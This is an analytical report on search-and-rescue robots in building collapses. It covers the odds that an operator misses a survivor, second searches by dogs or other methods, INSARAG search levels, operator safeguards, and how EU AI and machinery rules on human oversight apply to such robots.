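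Whether the robots did well at the World Trade Center depends on the measure. Murphy's main measure is the rescue community's acceptance of them. But by her own account, rescuers walked away from the robots several times, turned down one model, and probably used the others less than they could have. She gives good reasons for the low use, such as the danger of the pile and the fact that no task force had known about the robots. Still, acceptance is a generous standard for a search that found no survivors. An outside reviewer might have chosen a stricter one, such as the share of requests that produced a useful picture.

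Some video evidence is also missing. Someone recorded over the tapes of the two runs on 12 September. Police did not allow filming around the site, so most runs have no video showing the robot from outside or where it went in. Murphy also says that part of an article by another robot team, which joined on 24 September, misrepresents what happened before that team arrived, and the disaster cannot be repeated to settle the disagreement.

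None of these deployments had a comparison group. A commander with one robot and one open void will not, and should not, hold the robot back to test a pole camera instead. So we cannot tell from the records how many more voids a crew searched because it had a robot, or what a self-driving robot would have found in the same place. The records are much more useful for identifying conditions that experimenters had not thought to include, such as loose paper that a robot sinks into, a crane due to start work in 20 minutes, and an operator who has slept for three hours.

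Crews could make the records more useful without delaying a search. They could save every video and have rested people from outside the team review it afterwards, as the Florida firefighters did, and then count what the first viewers missed. The count would leave out anyone who never appeared on camera, but it would give an estimate of how often operators overlook a visible person in real rubble, which no competition or simulation has provided. If reviewers did this within hours, while the crew was still on site, they might also find someone in time for the crew to go back.

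## What a missed detection costs and which safeguards have been tested

The harm caused by a few seconds of inattention depends on what the operator overlooked and on what the rest of the team does next. A lapse may do no harm while the robot is in an empty corridor, but someone may die if it happens when the robot is beside a half-buried hand.

### How a lapse turns into harm

A missed detection can harm a victim even if rescuers don't abandon the building. The International Search and Rescue Advisory Group's guidelines (INSARAG, 2020) place a site with confirmed survivors in category A if the rescue should take less than 12 hours and in category B if it should take longer. A site where someone may be alive is category C. If an operator misses the only visible sign of life in a building, the building stays in category C, and the person inside waits behind every confirmed rescue in the area.

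The harm from responding late to a true alarm varies more. In the CSIRO team's first Brisbane mission, more than ten minutes passed before the operator looked at a correct detection of the survivor mannequin. Murphy puts the average time to get a survivor out at ten hours, so a ten-minute delay would add less than 2%. But ten minutes could be fatal to someone who is bleeding heavily, and it is half of the 20 minutes that one World Trade Center crew had before the cranes restarted.

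A false alarm can put rescuers in danger. If an operator mistakes a warm pipe for an arm and confirms a victim, the site moves up to category A or B, and a crew may tunnel under unstable slabs where nobody is trapped while a survivor at a category C site waits longer. The operator can reduce this risk by reporting a doubtful shape as a possible victim, so that a dog or a listening device can check it before anyone digs. This option should also make a cautious operator more willing to report the shape.

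The robot can also do harm directly. An operator who is reading the gas display may not see that the robot is tipping. The robot may then get stuck in the only passage and block the pole cameras too, or dislodge debris that was holding up a slab. The team will usually find out quickly that a robot is stuck and can try to free it, but nothing alerts the team to a missed victim, so it can only estimate the risk of missing one.

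### The chance that an "empty" void holds someone

Let *p* be the chance that a void holds a survivor, *f* the share of survivors that the robot flags, and *c* the share of those true flags that the operator confirms. The chance that a void reported empty still holds a survivor is

*p × (1 − f × c) / (1 − p × f × c)*

Suppose *p* is 10%, *f* is 80% and *c* is 90%. These numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that each void holds at most one survivor, that the operator looks only at what the robot flags, and that nobody reports a survivor in an empty void.

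Of 1,000 voids, 100 then hold a survivor. The robot flags 80 of these and the operator confirms 72, so 28 of the 928 voids reported empty (3.0%) still hold a survivor. The table shows how these figures change as the operator confirms fewer of the true flags.

| True flags confirmed | Survivors found | Missed because the robot raised no flag | Missed because the operator rejected the flag | Chance of a survivor in a void reported empty |
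|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 20 | 0 | 2.2% |
| 90% | 72 | 20 | 8 | 3.0% |
| 70% | 56 | 20 | 24 | 4.7% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 40 | 6.3% |

Suppose each void reported empty has a 3% chance of still holding a survivor, independent of the others. In a building with 30 such voids, there is a 60% chance that at least one holds a survivor.

Even an operator who confirms every true flag misses the 20 people the robot never flagged. Raising the share of true flags the operator confirms from 90% to 100% would save 8 more people. Searching the unflagged pictures and recognising half of the people the robot missed would save 10, but it would take much longer because there are far more unflagged pictures than flagged ones.

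An operator might confirm only half of the true flags because they are mixed with false ones, which the calculation leaves out. If the robot flags 20% of the 900 empty voids, the operator sees 180 false flags and 80 true ones, so 31% are true. If only one void in 100 holds a survivor, there are 8 true flags and 198 false ones, so only 4% are true. An operator who rejected every flag without looking would then be right 96% of the time but would miss every survivor. Laboratory studies suggest that people become more reluctant to report targets as they learn how rare the targets are, so the operator's confirmation rate would probably be lowest in buildings where few voids hold survivors.

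### What a second search adds

Suppose a second team searches the 928 voids with an equally good robot and operator. If the two teams' mistakes are unrelated, the second team finds 72% of the remaining 28 people, or about 20. That leaves about 8, and the chance of a survivor in a void that both teams reported empty falls to 0.9%.

The mistakes are probably related, though. If 14 of the 28 missed people are behind slabs or so thickly covered in dust that no camera could show them, the first search found 72 of the 86 people it could have seen, or 84%. An equally good second search would find about 12 of the 14 who are still visible and leave 16 people undetected.

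After a camera search, searching again by another method could find more of the missed survivors than repeating the camera search, even if the other method is less sensitive overall. For example, a dog that finds only 60% of survivors would be expected to find 60% of those the camera missed, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the camera's.

| Second search | Survivors still missed | Chance of a survivor in a void reported empty |
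|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 3.0% |
| Another robot, with unrelated mistakes | 8 | 0.9% |
| Another robot, when 14 people are invisible to any camera | 16 | 1.8% |
| A dog that finds 60% | 11 | 1.2% |

In this example, the dog is worse than the robot at finding people but is the better choice for the second search, because it can smell people the robot's camera missed in dust or darkness. In practice, a dog and a camera would share some blind spots, such as a person sealed in deep under concrete. A listening device has different blind spots, since it can pick up tapping from behind a slab but not an unconscious person.

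The searchers also need to work independently of each other. A second operator who hears that the first found nothing will expect an empty void and may look less carefully. FEMA already sends in a second dog, and Public Safety Canada has separate specialists for dogs and for technical search equipment. A team could treat the robot as one more search method and have the dog handler search before hearing what the robot's operator saw.

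### Search levels and markings

International teams already build repetition into their searches. INSARAG divides the work into five levels, which a team may carry out in any order. INSARAG's manual and its one-page summary, *Annex B20* (2020), use different names for four of the levels.

| Level | Name in the manual | Name in the annex | What teams do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wide area assessment | Wide area assessment | Survey the damage, often from a vehicle or helicopter |
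| 2 | Worksite triage assessment | Sector assessment | Identify sites where a live rescue looks possible |
| 3 | Rapid search and rescue | Primary search and rescue | Search each site within a few hours, without going deep |
| 4 | Full search and rescue | Secondary search and rescue | Enter most or all of the voids where someone could survive |
| 5 | Total coverage search and recovery | Full coverage search and rescue | Search the whole site, often taking the building apart |

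The word "full" means level 4 in one document and level 5 in the other. A team told that a building has had a full search could therefore believe that someone has checked every void when a few remain unchecked. Giving the level number avoids this confusion.

INSARAG expects early searches to miss people. It suggests repeating a level 2 assessment at night or with more dogs, because the results may differ. At level 4, it has teams repeat their search techniques as they open up the structure. Even at level 5, which usually comes after the rescue phase, it allows for a "miracle" find of someone alive.

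After a level 3 search, coordinators send a team back for a level 4 search unless the first team has reported that the site doesn't need one. A robot's miss could do the most damage at this point, because a mistaken report of an empty void, along with a few other reports of empty voids, could persuade the first team that nobody needs to return. A single robot run seems too weak a reason to skip the level 4 search, at least when the robot could not reach every void and no dog has searched the site.

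Teams mark buildings to pass search results on to other teams. INSARAG requires marks for worksites and victims, and has an optional system for sites that a team can rule out. INSARAG treats a "Clear" mark as equivalent to a completed level 5 search. Teams may use this system only if they can search the site fully and quickly, or if strong evidence shows that no live rescue is possible. Seeing nobody in one void with a robot doesn't meet either condition for the whole building. A note such as "robot entered 8 m, nothing seen" would give the next team more information than "empty", and would not discourage them from looking again.

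These rules are from the 2020 guidelines. INSARAG endorsed a new edition in March 2026, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (INSARAG, 2026).

### Tests of safeguards for the operator

A second search catches mistakes the operator made in the first. Other safeguards are meant to prevent these mistakes or catch them during the first search. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards with search robots, mostly in simulation.

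#### Breaks and rotation

Breaks have the clearest effect on detection. Half an hour's rest fully restored it in Mackworth's participants, although they were watching a pointer rather than a robot's video. Two operators could alternate half-hour turns, but each would start a turn with little situation awareness. Bainbridge's plant operators came in at least 15 minutes early for this reason. If the robot operators did the same, each would get only 15 minutes of real rest between turns, or 45 minutes with three people in the rotation.

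A team could avoid most of the problem by changing operators between voids, when there is less to hand over. Many robot runs, including those at the World Trade Center, are short enough for this.

#### Inserted test targets

Airport baggage scanners can add an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then show the screener whether they caught it. Screeners see more targets this way and get feedback that real bags seldom provide. Similar software could add an image of a victim's dusty hand to a search robot's video.

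There is reason to expect inserted targets to help, since practice with frequent signals helped people in laboratory experiments, and so did feedback, but neither result came from rubble searches. The trials with search robots in Idaho, Nottingham and Birmingham used targets that were part of the scene, so they did not measure how much inserted targets would help.

Inserted targets would also let a team measure how often its operator misses a visible person. Suppose the software inserts 20 hands during a shift and the operator notices 18. The best estimate of the detection rate is 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. A team would need to combine results from many shifts before relying on the estimate. The estimate would also be too high if the inserted hands were easier to see than real ones.

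Using this method in a rescue carries a serious risk, because an operator who has seen twenty fake hands might dismiss a real one as another test. The software would have to reveal each fake as soon as the operator responds, and never insert one over a part of the picture that might show a real person. It may be safer to use inserted targets only in exercises and when reviewing old video, at least until someone has tested whether they slow the response to real victims.

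#### Adaptive automation and alarms

Adaptive automation changes what the robot does according to the state of the operator or the task. Researchers have tried it more directly with search robots than they have the other safeguards, but its measured benefits are mainly in driving the robot. Panagopoulos and colleagues built a controller that led to fewer collisions than its predecessor, but nobody measured whether its users missed fewer victims.

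Alarms have to be rare enough for the operator to take them seriously. Combining repeated sightings into one report, as the CSIRO team did, reduces the number of alarms but doesn't help when the software has overlooked someone. An alarm can then only warn the operator of conditions that make misses likely, such as dust on the lens, a gap the robot passed without turning its camera towards it, or video that froze for four seconds.

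#### Reviewing the recording

Unlike someone watching live, a person reviewing the video can pause on a gap that was on screen for only one second, and the review doesn't require anyone at the joystick. The World Trade Center tape shows that a review can find what several people have missed, but one tape is not enough to estimate how often reviews succeed.

The reviewer should first watch the video without the detector's boxes and without knowing the operator's verdict. Otherwise, automation bias could lead the reviewer and the operator to make the same mistake. Reviewing all the video takes at least as long as the original search, so a small team might begin with the voids where survival is most likely and those with the worst picture. A review cannot find anyone who never appeared on camera, so it should not replace a search dog.

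### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design systems that the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*).

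The provider must also enable operators to "remain aware" of automation bias. For a search robot, that might mean an on-screen warning or an hour of training. Either would be a weak safeguard by itself, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The requirement to help operators detect malfunctions is more promising, because it could lead a provider to show which areas the detector scanned poorly.

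Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and with some exceptions for police and border control. If the same rule applied to search robots, nobody would have to check a void that the software had passed over. A consent rule for reporting victims would have the same gap.

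Testing whether oversight works is also hard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address human oversight requirements. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but would have to stage software mistakes to find out whether an operator notices them.

#### Whether the AI Act covers rescue robots

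According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk either because it has a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act or because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment.

The Annex III list includes software that dispatches emergency services, sets their priorities or sorts emergency patients by urgency. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that search and rescue organisations can count as emergency services. In one example, which is close to a rubble search, a commander's tool combines data from rescuers, drones and autonomous rescue robots to show where casualties are and how warm they are. The tool falls within the listed use, but the draft exempts it from high-risk status because it only organises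 existing facts and doesn't rank the casualties.

By this reasoning, software that shows the operator a warm patch on a map would probably be exempt, while software that ranks voids for crews to dig would probably be high-risk. A report that a void is empty is harder to classify because it looks like a fact but is an inference that may be wrong 3% of the time, and it affects where crews go next. The final guidelines should treat such a report as an evaluation if coordinators use it to decide which sites need another search.

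Developers who rely on an exemption must still register the system in an EU database, though by a simpler procedure, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 14 will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems for public authorities that are on the market before the rules apply have until 2 August 2030 to comply, which could cover robots that public fire services already own.

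The same law changed the second route for machines, so Article 14 will no longer apply to them directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's separate rules on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The EU's rules for autonomous machines

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It has no exemption for rescue equipment, so it should cover a ground robot built for fire services. Drones probably fall outside it where EU aviation law already sets the safety requirements.

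It also excludes machines specially designed for the military or police. Many larger tracked robots were designed for bomb disposal, so a rescue team could use a robot that never had to meet these requirements. The exclusion for research machines covers only temporary use in laboratories. A university that builds a robot and takes it to a collapsed building in the EU may count as its manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use.

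For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation describes a "supervisory function", through which a person monitors the machine remotely but not continuously. This function must:

- give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning
- alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, including ones that are about to happen
- let the supervisor only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state
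- allow those actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device

The second requirement is a sensible response to the research on attention because it doesn't rely on a person to notice every problem on a screen where little usually happens. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving it orders.

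The other requirements fit a warehouse better than a collapsed building, where a robot can seldom give anyone a complete view of its surroundings. The operator of a search robot also needs to do more than stop and start it, such as mark a doorway for it to explore. That would probably need controls beyond what the regulation calls the supervisory function.

The hardest requirement to meet may be that the machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. If losing the radio link makes that function inactive, the robot would have to stop where it is, even if it could safely drive back into radio range. The regulation allows a design to fall short of a requirement that current technology cannot fully meet, as long as it comes as close as possible. A manufacturer might rely on this to let a robot retrace its route, but the regulation is unclear on whether that would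 be allowed.

A trapped survivor would count as an "exposed person", meaning anyone in the area where a machine could injure them. The manufacturer therefore has to consider the risk that the robot will hit or crush the person it is looking for. The regulation is mainly about injuries that the machine causes, for example by disturbing the rubble, so it deals much less well with a robot that fails to help a victim because it drives past without detecting them.

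### Standard tests for response robots

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed tests for emergency response robots, and the standards organisation ASTM International publishes them. Operators drive robots through standard obstacles and carry out set tasks by remote control. One test measures how much detail an operator can make out through the robot's camera, which matters because an operator who cannot see a hand clearly will find few victims. Rescue services can use the tests to compare robots before buying one.

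Such a test of the camera measures what operators can see when they know there is something to look for. It cannot show whether they would notice a hand in the fortieth void after searching 39 empty ones. A rescue service could add a longer trial in which dummies are rare and half buried. It could use the result to estimate the number missing from the calculation, which is the chance that its own operator and robot together find a person who is there.
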